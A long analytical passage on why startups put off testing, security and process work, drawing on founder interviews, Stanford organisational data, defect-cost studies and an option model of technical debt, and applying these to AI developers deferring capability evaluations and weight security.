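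Outside pressure didn't reliably help. Large customers ran automated security checks and sent long lists of false alarms, which the team had to go through again whenever a new customer used the same tool. Freelance testers probed the system, hoping to be paid. Ko found most of this work unhelpful. Company 6's clients in Ireland spent two days looking at how the company worked, which is probably a better way to change a supplier's practices than sending it scanner results.

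Ko studied only one company and had never worked as a professional software engineer before. Her diary also leaned towards events that upset or frustrated her. But unlike the founders in the post-mortems, she recorded her reasons before she knew how things would turn out.

### Shortcuts that nobody paid for

This regret can also be read differently, because most startups close, and nobody has to repair the code of one that does. Giardino and colleagues use the term "debt amnesty" for technical debt that disappears because a feature or product has failed. A company that was going to close anyway did well to save the time that tests would have taken.

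Suppose 100 startups skip automated testing. Eighty close within a few years because too few people want what they sell. Of the 20 that survive, 15 spend months adding tests and wish they had begun sooner. A researcher who interviews only the survivors will hear regret from three quarters of them, although skipping tests caused problems for only 15 of the original 100.

AnswerDash shows why a founder might accept that bargain knowingly. The company could afford to rebuild its product if it raised money, and would probably have no product to rebuild otherwise. The bargain works out badly for a company that survives but never has enough money to repair what it built. Whether it is good on average depends on the odds and the costs, which a formal model can set out more exactly.

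Missing companies can also bias the evidence the other way. Perhaps ten of those 80 startups closed because their untested product failed in front of customers, as Flowtab's did. Interviews with survivors would miss them too, and so make the shortcut look less harmful than it was. The 88 post-mortems suggest that misjudged products and broken teams are at least as much of a problem as poor quality, but we can't estimate the proportions from them. Founders who feel no regret aren't neutral either, since C7 and C11 were still in business and it is easier to forgive a shortcut when the company survives it.

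The interviews show fairly convincingly that many founders know they are taking shortcuts and have reasons for it. This evidence doesn't establish that startups would do better by adopting good practices earlier.

Those reasons cover only what the company stands to gain or lose. If one of the weaknesses AnswerDash left open had exposed a customer's data, closing the company would not have made the data private again.

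## Company statistics on whether early formal process helps

Founders who wish they had adopted better practices sooner may be wrong about how much those practices would have helped. Instead of relying on founders' opinions, a few researchers have compared outcomes at companies that organised themselves differently. But startups don't formalise at random. A company with plenty of money, experienced managers and keen customers will probably formalise early and also do well, whether or not formalising early helps.

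### Founders' first models

The most detailed data come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. Its researchers began interviewing people at young technology firms in Silicon Valley in 1994 and tracked the firms until June 2001. Firms qualified if they were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees.

Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, described the first 100 firms. They asked each founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and about two thirds could describe one. Some drew on universities, Japanese companies or Hewlett-Packard. Others rejected the idea, including one who called models "a source of failure for start-ups".

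The models covered why employees would stay, how the firm would choose them and how it would coordinate their work. In later papers the researchers distinguished five common types and left the other combinations unclassified.

- **Engineering:** people stay for interesting work, the firm hires them for their skills, and colleagues keep one another on track.
- **Star:** people stay for interesting work, the firm hires for long-term potential, and professionals largely manage themselves.
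- **Commitment:** people stay because the firm feels like a family, the firm hires those who fit in, and colleagues keep one another on track.
- **Bureaucracy:** people stay for interesting work, the firm hires them for their skills, and written procedures coordinate what they do.
- **Autocracy:** people stay for the pay, the firm hires them for their skills, and the boss tells them what to do.

Bureaucracy is the closest of these to high process maturity, although it concerns the management of people and not testing or security.

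Baron and colleagues at Stanford asked whether a founder's model outlasted the circumstances that produced it. Sociologists call it imprinting when a young organisation keeps features it took on from the conditions at its founding, even after those conditions have changed. The researchers found that the founder's model influenced when a firm adopted particular personnel policies and how soon it hired its first full-time personnel manager. It also predicted how much administration a firm had years later, whereas the current chief executive's model did not. This makes it less likely that founders had simply adjusted their memories to suit the present, because then the chief executive's account of the present should have been the better predictor.

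Imprinting may prolong the predicted effect of managers' experience. The Irish interviews showed that a company's first process often came from a manager's previous job, and the Stanford data suggest that the way a company starts can still affect it years later.

The founder's model doesn't always last, though. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compared founders' models with those of the chief executives at 156 firms. At 94 of them, or 60 percent, both models belonged to the same type. Another count in the same paper has 49 percent of firms changing, rather than 40 percent, probably because it includes moves from one unclassified model to another. Only eight founders had a bureaucratic model, but 26 firms had one by the time of the interviews, and 12 of those had started with the engineering model. So a fair number of these companies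 became more formal as they aged, although none of the 11 whose founders had a commitment model became bureaucratic.

### What happened to companies that changed

Hannan and colleagues then looked at what happened to the firms after the interviews. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, disappeared without trace, or sold itself in a deal that press reports and analysts described as a failure. By June 2001, 28 of the 154 firms in this part of the study had failed.

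The table compares firms that had changed their model, hired an outside chief executive, or both, with firms that had done neither. The estimates control for industry, revenue, venture capital, market conditions and other factors. "Unclear" marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Outcome | Firms | New model only | Outside chief executive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of failure | 154 | 3.3 times as high | 0.9 times (unclear) | 3.1 times as high |
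| Rate of going public | 119 | 0.6 times (unclear) | 1.6 times (unclear) | 1.4 times (unclear) |
| Monthly growth in market value after going public | 42 | 5% lower | 1% lower (unclear) | 3% lower |

Replacing the founder with an outsider had no clear effect on failure, though it seems like a bigger upheaval than changing how the company treats its staff. Hannan and colleagues think changing that treatment is worse because it breaks the understanding employees had when they joined.

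The tripling is a rough estimate because it is based on only 28 failures. The 95 percent confidence interval for a new model alone runs from about 1.2 to 9 times the risk. The effect on market value is also uncertain. Hannan and colleagues calculate that a 5 percent monthly difference would leave the unchanged firm worth 5.8 times as much after three years. But in their equation, differences between firms also fade slightly each month, which lowers the figure to about 3.6. Both figures are long extrapolations from 42 firms that went public around the dot-com boom.

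Staff turnover is one way a change of model could do this damage. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) uses annual turnover figures for 101 of the firms, covering 327 company-years between 1991 and 1995. It analyses the square root of turnover, and the percentages here are converted from its results. In its simplest model, typical turnover was about 7 percent a year at firms that kept the founder's model, about 11 percent where one of the three elements had changed and about 21 percent where all three had. The paper gives the rise for a change in all three as only 3.92 points, because it squares the difference between the two square roots instead of squaring each root before subtracting. Allowing for the firm's age, size and changes of leadership made almost no difference to the estimate.

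The extra departures seem to have come mainly from the longest-serving employees, and higher turnover was associated with weaker performance afterwards. A company that formalises late may therefore lose the people who know the most about its product. Founders in the interviews seldom mentioned this risk and mostly talked about repairing code.

Sixteen firms in the turnover data switched to a bureaucratic model from the engineering model or an unclassified one. They had significantly higher turnover than 22 firms that started in much the same way and didn't change. Firms that began as bureaucracies had low turnover, and Baron and colleagues suggest that their founders may have expected growth and hired people who could handle it. One such founder, who came from a large technology company, set up systems suited to a much bigger firm, and her company had yet to use some of them fully.

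The data don't show that startups should be formal from the beginning. Only three firms with turnover figures started as bureaucracies and stayed that way, and their turnover wasn't clearly lower than that of firms that kept the engineering model. The advantage therefore seems to have come from not changing models. Firms with bureaucratic founders also didn't survive or go public at a clearly different rate from those with engineering founders, although only eight firms had bureaucratic founders. Firms with the commitment model did best on both measures. None of the 11 failed, and they went public at about three times the rate of firms with the engineering model.

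The main confounder is trouble. A company that is running out of money may rewrite its rules, lose staff and then fail, all for the same reason. Baron and colleagues couldn't date the changes of model, so high turnover may sometimes have come first. The evidence on failure is better in this respect, because the changes had happened before the researchers started counting failures. Hannan and colleagues also searched for conditions that predicted a change of model and found none beyond industry, revenue and age. They add that firms with new models had normal valuations on the day they went public, when investors should have noticed any hidden weakness. I would put less weight on the last argument than they do, since

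 investors in the late 1990s were not looking very hard.

For an AI developer, the lesson probably depends on how much a new practice changes what employees signed up for. Logging who copies a file changes little, while giving a committee the power to stop releases changes a lot for researchers who joined because they could run their own projects, as they would under the star model. Baron and colleagues estimate very high turnover for the only firm in the turnover data that went from the star model to bureaucracy, but one firm is weak evidence.

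### Management systems and growth

Budgets, sales targets and project milestones resemble engineering process more than a founder's view of employees does. Accounting researchers call such routines management control systems. In *Management control systems in early-stage startup companies*, Davila and Foster (2007) studied when 78 startups adopted each of 46 such systems, in eight categories from financial planning to product development and partnerships.

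Companies with more employees, venture capital or international operations adopted systems faster, and faster adoption in turn affected company size. Chief executives who had adopted fewer systems had shorter tenures. Davila and Foster interpret this as a sign that founding a company and managing one require different people. Boards may have replaced chief executives for neglecting these systems, but a company's struggles may also explain both why it had no time for budgets and why it lost its chief executive.

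*Smart Startups Don't Wait to Set Up Accounting Systems*, a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the same research, reports that firms that quickly set up budgets and financial monitoring grew faster in revenue and staff, and that their valuations rose more between rounds of venture funding. Foster said that he and Davila could not prove which caused which, but that both were clearly happening. He added that growth tended to come within a year of setting up the systems, although managers can rarely predict exactly when it will come.

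That timing is suggestive, but managers can prepare for growth without predicting it exactly. Suppose a startup raises $10 million in March. It hires a finance manager, who sets up a budget in April, and 20 salespeople, who double revenue by the following spring. The budget came before the growth, but the $10 million paid for both the finance manager and the salespeople.

These results may not apply to the smallest companies. Gomez Conde and colleagues (2021) note that research on control systems has mostly studied startups with at least the minimum structure of a medium-sized firm. Smaller startups often lack the resources to run formal controls properly, or can coordinate well enough without them, for example when six people share a room.

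*Revisiting Burns and Stalker* (Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch, 2006) reports that internet ventures studied between 1996 and 2001 performed better when their founding teams had more formal and specialised roles, and more administration. Burns and Stalker had argued in 1961 that loosely organised firms do better than rigid ones in fast-changing industries. Sine and his colleagues expected the opposite for new companies, because these have no settled roles to loosen.

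In the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Faculty research profile David Kirsch*, Kirsch described what seems to be the same study and said that structure "is correlated with better performance over time" among early internet service providers. This doesn't show that structure caused the better performance, because experienced founders may divide up the work more clearly and also make better decisions about everything else. The finding also concerns who does which job, and a founding team can have very clear roles without giving anyone the job of testing.

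### Why companies adopt systems

Davila and Foster also wrote a 2009 paper with Li about why young companies adopt systems for managing product development. According to IESE Insight's *Manager´s background improves control system performance*, companies adopted these systems earlier when the systems fitted a manager's experience.

In a related working paper, Davila, Foster and colleagues list the reasons managers gave. Some were external, such as a contract with another firm or the need to convince outsiders that the development process was sound. The internal reasons were a manager's background, learning by doing, a need to focus, or a reaction to problems.

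A manager's background matches the experience prediction, while contracts, legitimacy and problems match the trigger prediction. Learning by doing and the need to focus don't fit either prediction well, since a team might write down a routine that already works even if no accident or outside demand prompts it to.

An experienced manager may introduce a system long before events would have prompted it, so the average adoption date for startups is a poor guide to when a particular startup will adopt one.

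Davila and colleagues found that these reasons were associated with faster adoption and with product development performance. In a separate survey of mature firms, they found that firms had more formal systems when partners mattered more to product development, so outside pressure is not limited to startups. But a company that adopts a system to reassure a partner has a reason to make it look good on paper, and the adoption date doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

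### Whether late fixes cost more

Software engineers have long argued for starting early because mistakes become much more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a system. A wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that describe the wrong behaviour. The best-known chart of this effect comes from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which used data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, the cost of a fix rose about a hundredfold before the software reached its users.

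Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the claim to Boehm's book or related work. One later paper listed nine sources for the claim, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. Participants from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between late and early fixes on large projects, but did not provide the underlying data. Some published increases were smaller. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

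Menzies and colleagues tested the claim with records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. The median project had six people and lasted 61 days. Developers logged their time and noted when they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it caught, so their figures include the time spent finding defects as well as fixing them.

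The table gives the median minutes per defect. Unit tests check one piece of code, integration tests check whether the pieces work together, and system tests check the whole product.

| Where the mistake arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

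The largest increase in the medians was threefold, for planning mistakes that remained until unit testing, and it was the only increase that passed the researchers' statistical tests. Even the slowest tenth of fixes showed nothing close to a hundredfold rise.

This is good evidence against a general law that delay steeply increases the time fixes take, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect. Menzies and colleagues were looking for very large effects and deliberately used tests that ignored small ones. Fix times also varied a lot within each stage. Most of the median fix times for integration testing are higher than those for the first review, and a company might care about even a 50 percent increase.

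The sample is a poor match for startups because every team used the Team Software Process, in which developers plan in detail, record their time, and review their own and each other's work with help from a trained coach. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. These teams had already adopted the kind of practices that startups put off, and catching many mistakes early may have kept the remaining ones quick to fix. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may persist in projects with poor engineering discipline, in complex architectures and in software that must be especially reliable.

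Their data also end before delivery. "Late" there usually means a few weeks into a project, whereas a growing startup may be repairing code that customers have relied on for three years. The surveys that found architecture debt peaking during growth are closer to that situation, though they relied on opinions instead of time logs. Both results can be true if most mistakes stay easy to fix and a few decisions, such as how to store data, become very hard to reverse.

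### Security and safety work

The study by Menzies and colleagues reveals little about security or safety, because they didn't separate security flaws from other defects or account for how serious each defect was. A misspelled label and a flaw that exposes every customer's password would count equally if each took ten minutes to fix.

They also measured the time needed to fix a defect, which is different from the effort needed to introduce a practice. A company that starts reviewing code in its third year has to train more people and change more habits than it would have in its first, and a record of minutes per defect doesn't include that work. The Stanford data on staff turnover are more relevant, though they cover employment rather than code reviews.

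For security, the harm done before a fix can matter far more than the work the fix takes. Suppose an AI developer leaves its model weights open to all 60 employees for two years, then spends an afternoon restricting access to five. That might have taken just as long on the first day. But if the company kept no access logs in those two years, it can't find out whether anyone copied the weights, however much it spends now.

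Evaluations are easier to do late in one respect, because a developer that has kept its old models can test them in the third year for roughly what the same tests would have cost in the first. But it can't use the results to decide whether to release a model that people have already been using for two years.

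## A model of when putting off a practice is rational

A founder who skips automated tests is betting that the product will probably fail before the missing tests matter. *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) expresses this bet as a formula. The working paper is theoretical, with no empirical results, and its numbers are illustrative.

In this model, a shortcut is like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. The company pays a little now for a rough version of its product. If customers want the product, the company can pay to repair the shortcuts. If the product fails, the company lets the option lapse, because nobody has to repair the shortcuts in a failed product.

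### The rule

In the simplest version of the model, a company builds one product to find out whether customers want it, and always gets a clear answer. It can build the product properly or take a shortcut. The example values in the last column do not come from the working paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C_r | Cost of building the product properly | 10 |
| C_s | Cost of building it with the shortcut | 4 |
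| D | Cost of repairing the shortcut later, if the product succeeds | 12 |
| p | Probability that the product succeeds | 0.3 or 0.6 |
| δ | Value today of one unit paid or received later (1 means that delay makes no difference) | 1 |
| ΔΠ | How much more the company could reuse from the proper version than from the rough one if the product fails | 2 |

The company should take the shortcut when

C_r − C_s > δ[pD + (1 − p)ΔΠ]

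The left side is what the company saves today, which is 6 in the example. The right side is its expected later loss. The product succeeds with probability p, in which case the company pays for the repair, and fails with probability 1 − p, in which case the company has less to reuse in whatever it builds next. The value of a successful product doesn't appear in the rule because the company gets that value whether or not it puts off the practice, as long as the value exceeds the cost of the repair.

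At p = 0.3, the right side is 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.0, which is less than 6. Putting the work off is therefore the better choice, even though the repair would cost twice what the shortcut saved. At p = 0.6, the right side is 7.2 + 0.8 = 8.0, so the company should do the work at the start. The two choices are equally good at p = 0.4.

The example fits a product that people already use, because the repair bill of 12 is more than the 10 it would have cost to build the whole product properly. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari point out that before launch a company would never pay more for a repair than for a fresh start. After launch, a rebuild can cost more than the original would have, because the company has to move live data and preserve behaviour that customers rely on. If D were 10, the break-even probability would be 0.5.

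Under this rule, the popular advice to take the most shortcuts when success is least certain suits a company that will close if the product fails, but many companies change direction instead and keep what they can. If ΔΠ is 7 instead of 2, the right side is 8.5 at p = 0.3 and never falls below 7, so the company should build properly however unlikely success is.

In a longer version of the model, the company runs a series of experiments and revises its estimated chance of success after each one. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a company that puts its chance at 30 percent should treat 100 hours of future repair work as equivalent to about 23 hours of work today. But as postponed repairs accumulate, the company must be more confident of success before it expands. The required confidence rises from 57 percent with no backlog to 88 percent with the largest backlog in the calculation.

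If the debt does no harm in the meantime, the best time to repair it is when the company commits to growing. A company that adds tests only after its product has become popular, as the trigger prediction implies, may therefore be acting sensibly. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari propose checking this in code histories. They expect a burst of repairs when a product proves successful before the company raises money, and no burst when the company raises money first. AnswerDash doesn't settle whether they are right, because it already had both funding and customers when it rebuilt its product.

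### Who decides when the bill arrives

The programmers Steve Freeman and Chris Matts had an earlier, gloomier version of the comparison. In an interview for InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), they describe the company as selling an option instead of buying one. It collects a small benefit at once, and somebody else later decides when it must pay. For example, a big new client may need the software on another platform, or a regulator may require a new report. The company then has to repair the code in a hurry, at a cost it couldn't predict.

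Unlike Freeman and Matts's version, the simple rule assumes the company knows D. Freeman and Matts are probably closer to the truth for safety work, because a developer that hasn't tested its model for dangerous abilities can't know how much work the results would have created.

The option model also assumes that a company has to pay for the repair to grow. That is reasonable for the dental booking program, which can't serve a clinic in another time zone until someone fixes the appointments. But a language model can serve a million users without anyone having tested whether it helps people make weapons. A company may have to pay for a practice like that only if a customer or regulator demands it.

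If there is only an even chance that anyone ever does, the expected cost of catching up at p = 0.6 falls from 7.2 to 3.6, and the right side of the rule falls from 8.0 to 4.4. A company that would otherwise have started early now prefers to wait. This is one reason to expect AI developers to put off safety practices for longer than software startups put off repairs to their code.

### Shortcuts that cost something every day

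Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a debt "strategic" if the company has to deal with it only if it succeeds, and "toxic" if it burdens the company for as long as it remains. Their test is whether a company that closed tomorrow would already have had to deal with any of the consequences. Settings written directly into the code are strategic debt, because nobody has to tidy them up after a closure. An open security hole, unprotected data or a database without backups is toxic, because it can do damage on any day, whether or not customers want the product.

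They prove that a toxic shortcut is never better than the same shortcut without the hazard. This is close to true by definition, since they assume that both versions cost the same. A toxic shortcut can still beat building the product properly. It did so in 7 to 18 percent of the situations they examined in one set of calculations, which assumed a 15 percent risk of disaster in each of six periods. The model therefore implies that a company should weigh the daily risk against the saving, not that it should remove every hazard immediately.

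"Epistemic debt" is a shortcut that spoils the measurement itself. A startup that doesn't record what its users do can't tell whether they want the product, so it wastes even the small amount it spent on the rough version. In *Scaling ML Products At Startups*, Dhingra and Sood (2023) tolerate most shortcuts, writing that "startups are financed by technical debt". But they warn against switching off logs to save on storage, because errors then take much longer to diagnose.

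The working paper doesn't classify safety practices at AI developers. Its definitions suggest the following.

| Practice put off | Type of debt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation for dangerous abilities | Epistemic before release, also toxic afterwards | The developer can't judge whether release is safe, and once outsiders have the model, somebody could misuse it on any day |
| Weight security | Toxic | Somebody could steal the weights on any day, even if the company never finds a customer |
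| Incident response plan | Strategic until the model has users, then toxic | With users, a slow response makes any accident worse |
| Documentation for new staff | Strategic | The company needs most of it only if it grows |
| Records of training data and test results | Epistemic | Staff may be unable to reconstruct later what went into a model or which version they tested |

Some of these entries depend on the company. Poor weight security matters less if the model is too weak to be worth stealing or if the developer is about to publish the weights. Documentation becomes more urgent when staff start to leave. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari recommend asking the closure question again once outsiders start to depend on a shortcut. An AI developer should probably also ask it whenever it trains a much more capable model, since relying on password protection may be reckless for the new weights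 even if it was adequate for the old ones.

Evaluation is the hardest practice to classify. In the working paper, the experiment is meant to show whether customers want the product. A developer can get a clear answer to that even from a model that also explains how to make nerve agents. Under the strict definition, skipping tests for dangerous abilities is therefore epistemic debt only if the developer is also trying to learn whether the model is safe to release. Any developer with a safety framework has committed itself to finding that out, because it can't apply the framework's thresholds without test results.

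Whether an untested model counts as toxic depends on whose losses are included. In the proofs, a hazard matters only to the extent that the company itself stands to lose from it. If all the harm falls on people outside the company, the loss in the formula is zero and the untested model looks like harmless strategic debt.

### An accident that mostly harms other people

The example can be extended to include those strangers. The accident and its figures below are additions to the working paper's model.

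Suppose the shortcut includes releasing an AI model without testing it for dangerous abilities, and that p is 0.3. There is a 1 percent chance of an accident that the tests would have prevented. The accident would do 550 units of damage. The company could pay for 50 before it ran out of money, and other people would bear the remaining 500. The expected cost is 0.5 for the company and 5 for everyone else.

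| Expected cost of the shortcut | To the company | To everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Repair if the product succeeds | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Less to reuse if it fails | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Accident: the company's share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accident: other people's share | – | 5.0 |
| Total, against a saving of 6 | 5.5 | 10.5 |

The company still puts the tests off, because 5.5 is less than 6. On average, the delay gains the company 0.5, but the company and the people it might harm lose a combined 4.5. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if harm to others isn't counted.

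The company may well never regret the delay. Leaving accidents aside, there is a 70 percent chance that the product fails and the delay leaves the company 4 units better off. If the product succeeds, the company is 6 units worse off, because it saved 6 and then spent 12. Its founders may then tell an interviewer that they should have started earlier, even though waiting was a good bet for the company. In both cases there is a 99 percent chance that no accident happens, and then nothing draws the founders' attention to the risk to other people.

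Regret in this example depends on how much the repair costs, so it is a poor guide to whether deferring was right. An accident wouldn't necessarily make it a better one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. If a stranger uses a model to plan an attack, the model's developer may never hear about it.

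Founders also care about things other than their company's finances. Some of AnswerDash's engineers objected to leaving security weaknesses open even though the company had little to lose. But such regret depends on people's consciences and on whether they learn of the harm, and the software studies offer little evidence of how often it changes what a company does.

### When the company can no longer buy the repair

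Putting off a practice is attractive in the model because the company keeps the right to pay D later and fix the problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) summarises Adner and Levinthal's 2004 argument that a staged decision is an option only if the company has a credible right to act later, its possible loss is limited, and it still has a meaningful decision to make when the time comes.

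Publishing a model's weights removes that later decision. If evaluations done after release show that the developer should have kept the model private, the developer cannot recall the copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore emphasizes what developers do before an open release.

Theft has the same effect, even though the developer didn't choose it. Tightening access afterwards protects only later models. A failed startup's bad code usually disappears with the company, but copies of an AI model can outlive the company that trained it, so closing down limits the founders' losses but not other people's.

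A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it if late tests go badly, although it can't undo harm that has already happened. A company that intends to publish a model's weights could therefore offer hosted access first and publish only after the evaluations are complete. This would delay publication somewhat, but the company could still use the results to decide whether to publish.

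How much an irreversible release matters also depends on what other developers have already published. The safety report calls this marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. People could already download more capable open models than Reflection's Beam, so a mistake with Beam is less serious than the same mistake with the strongest open model. But the report also warns that small increases in risk can add up.

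### How much of the cost comes back

The accident example leaves out the ways harm to other people can become expensive for the company. At p = 0.3, the company would change its mind if it had to bear just over a tenth of the outside cost, because its own expected cost would then exceed 6. At p = 0.1, its own expected cost is only 3.5, so it would have to bear more than half. Outside pressure therefore has to be strongest on the companies that are least likely to succeed.

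Courts could shift some of the cost back to developers by making them pay for the harm they cause. According to the safety report, it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do this, partly because several companies may share responsibility for one accident. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) adds that a company can't pay more than it has, so the victims bear the rest of the loss. The company in the example already loses everything in an accident, so a stricter court couldn't make it pay more.

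This limit matters most for small developers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that a sudden liability of $20 billion would plausibly bankrupt many frontier startups but none of the largest technology companies. That judgement rests on financial figures from mid-2025, and some of these startups have grown a lot since. Still, $20 billion is more than four times FutureSearch's estimate of Reflection's total funding.

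Insurance could get around the limit, because the company pays before the accident. If the insurer in the example covered all 550 units and charged a company 5.5 for the risk, or nothing if it had run the tests, running them would become the cheaper choice. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance against catastrophes should be compulsory. Existing policies largely exclude catastrophes, and a company that couldn't pay for one has little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily.

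Customers more reliably make a developer bear the losses it causes, but mainly the losses that fall on them. Trout expects competition to encourage work on faults that annoy or harm a developer's customers, such as made-up answers, and much less work on preventing rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer selling access to several competing businesses. A safer model causes those businesses fewer costly accidents, so the developer can charge them more. It may still invest too little in safety, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy's model explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

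A developer also bears some of the consequences of an accident through its reputation, provided that people can tell whose model was involved. After a very bad accident, the public might blame the whole industry. The developer responsible would then bear only part of the reputational damage, and its more careful competitors would bear the rest.

Competition, however, gives developers a reason to put off safety practices. For a developer as well funded as Reflection, delaying a release by a month may matter much more than another tester's salary. The safety report notes that developers who hold back a model for more tests risk losing customers to less cautious ones. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari leave competition out of their model and acknowledge that it can justify more shortcuts than their rule allows. Trout suspects that many startups worry more about falling behind than about a rare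 liability, since falling behind is more likely to make them fail.

Startups also have a good reason to wait, because processes set up early can be wasted if the company changes direction. Dhingra and Sood, writing about how AI startups handle growing amounts of data, warn that optimising either too early or too late can kill a company. A startup that spends six months on elaborate tests for a product it then drops has used up money and time that might have kept it alive.

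The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work remains useful after the change, which ΔΠ measures. Reflection, for example, moved from coding agents to a general open model. Rules about who may copy unreleased weights and a habit of keeping access logs would be as useful after that move as before it. Tests of whether a coding agent deletes the wrong files would be only partly useful for a general model, and the company would need new tests for biology. The risk of wasted work is therefore a better reason to delay specialised evaluations than to delay weight security.

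## Studies of AI startups

Researchers who ask AI startups about work that mainly protects other people usually call it "responsible AI", a term that covers bias, privacy, transparency and safety. They have asked mostly about bias and privacy. None of the studies below looked at testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting model weights from theft.

Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, received survey responses from 225 AI startups between January and March 2021. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage US companies. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people outside the large technology firms, 12 of them from startups. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a study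 of three Finnish healthcare startups by Vakkuri and colleagues. Their own paper, *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), probably covers the same projects, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

| Study | Companies | Distance from a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vakkuri and colleagues, *Implementing Ethics in AI* | Healthcare startups, one with software that could affect diagnoses of memory illness | Very far: small projects for one medical use each |
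| Hopkins and Booth | Startups in real estate, shopping, pet care and language learning, the smallest with under 15 employees | Very far: one couldn't afford to train the same model twice |
| Bessen and colleagues | Startups about four years old, with 36 employees on average | Far: they sell AI products to particular industries |
| Winecoff and Watkins | Startups in healthcare, business analytics and fitness that had raised under $50 million or were no later than their Series B funding round | Far: most of those using deep learning adapted other people's models |

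Reflection AI spends $50 million on computing in about ten days. The difference in what these companies build may matter even more than the difference in spending. A startup that adapts an existing model inherits the safety work of the model's developer, including any gaps. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes how this divides responsibility. The startup knows little about how the developer designed the model, and the developer sees little of how the startup's customers use it. A frontier developer has no earlier developer's safety work to rely on, so if it skips a test, the companies that build on its model may not be able to make up for it.

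### What teams already knew

The Finnish projects provide some of the best support for the experience prediction. The developers had concerns about some of the ethical issues that interviewers raised, but *Implementing Ethics in AI* describes these concerns as "detached from their current work". No team had discussed how its system might affect the people it was for. This included the team working on memory illness, although people could take its test without supervision.

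The same developers felt strongly responsible for faults in their code. One said, "I aim to make error free software." They also mentioned documentation and audits, which software engineers already use, as ways to make a system more transparent, but these were of little help in dealing with ethical questions systematically. The developers seem to have taken responsibility for the problems their profession had taught them to recognize.

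Vakkuri and colleagues titled a 2020 paper on startup-like companies *"This is just a prototype"*. Being a prototype is a good reason to leave a product's code untidy, but a worse reason not to think about any patients who will try it. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a release it calls a preview.

By contrast, many of the American founders Winecoff and Watkins interviewed cared about scientific method. They described choosing data carefully and checking that their systems measured what they were supposed to. One company had academic collaborators validate its models independently. Although these companies were young and short of money, the finding that startups improvise at first doesn't describe them well, at least in the work their founders understood best. However, this evidence is what founders told two Princeton researchers about themselves, and founders are unlikely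 to tell a scientist that they don't care about rigor.

A company can also have relevant experience. Bessen and colleagues asked startups whether they had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Startups that had done any of these were 24 percentage points more likely to have ethical AI principles and 18 points more likely to have stopped using some training data because of their principles. A company that has set up one compliance routine may find the next one easier.

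The result for training data is weaker than it looks, because the same deletion of data could count on both sides of the comparison. A startup that deleted customer records in 2019 could report this both as complying with the GDPR and as following its own principles. Experience with the GDPR had no clear association with the other two costly steps in the survey, turning down business and dismissing an employee.

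None of these studies compared founders from large AI laboratories with other founders. That comparison would be the most useful one for predicting what companies like Reflection will do.

### Principles and costly steps

Bessen and colleagues report that 93 of the 160 startups (58 percent) in the main analysis of their 2021 survey had ethics principles. Only 6 percent of the companies they contacted replied, and those with principles may have been more willing to respond. But the ethics questions were numbers 50 to 52 in a survey that also covered data and privacy law, so an interest in ethics probably had little effect on which companies started it.

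Of the 93 startups with principles, 37 had turned down business because of them, 33 had stopped using some training data and 10 had dismissed someone. More than half had done at least one of these things. That is a fairly high share for companies this small, and suggests that many of the principles affected what the companies did. But the survey didn't measure how much business or data they gave up, so a startup that declined one unpromising customer counts the same as one that gave up half its revenue.

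Startups seem to have adopted principles more often where following them cost less. Startups that had not adopted principles were more likely to say that data was the most important resource in their market, and 45 of the 58 firms that said they had none used neural networks, which often need a lot of data. Frontier developers depend on enormous amounts of data, so on this evidence they would be among the firms more reluctant to adopt principles.

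The survey question closest to weight security was about how startups protected their data. Startups with principles were more likely to encrypt it and to log who had access, while contracts and passwords were about equally common in both groups. This fits the idea that some companies are more careful in general, so a company with one good practice tends to have several.

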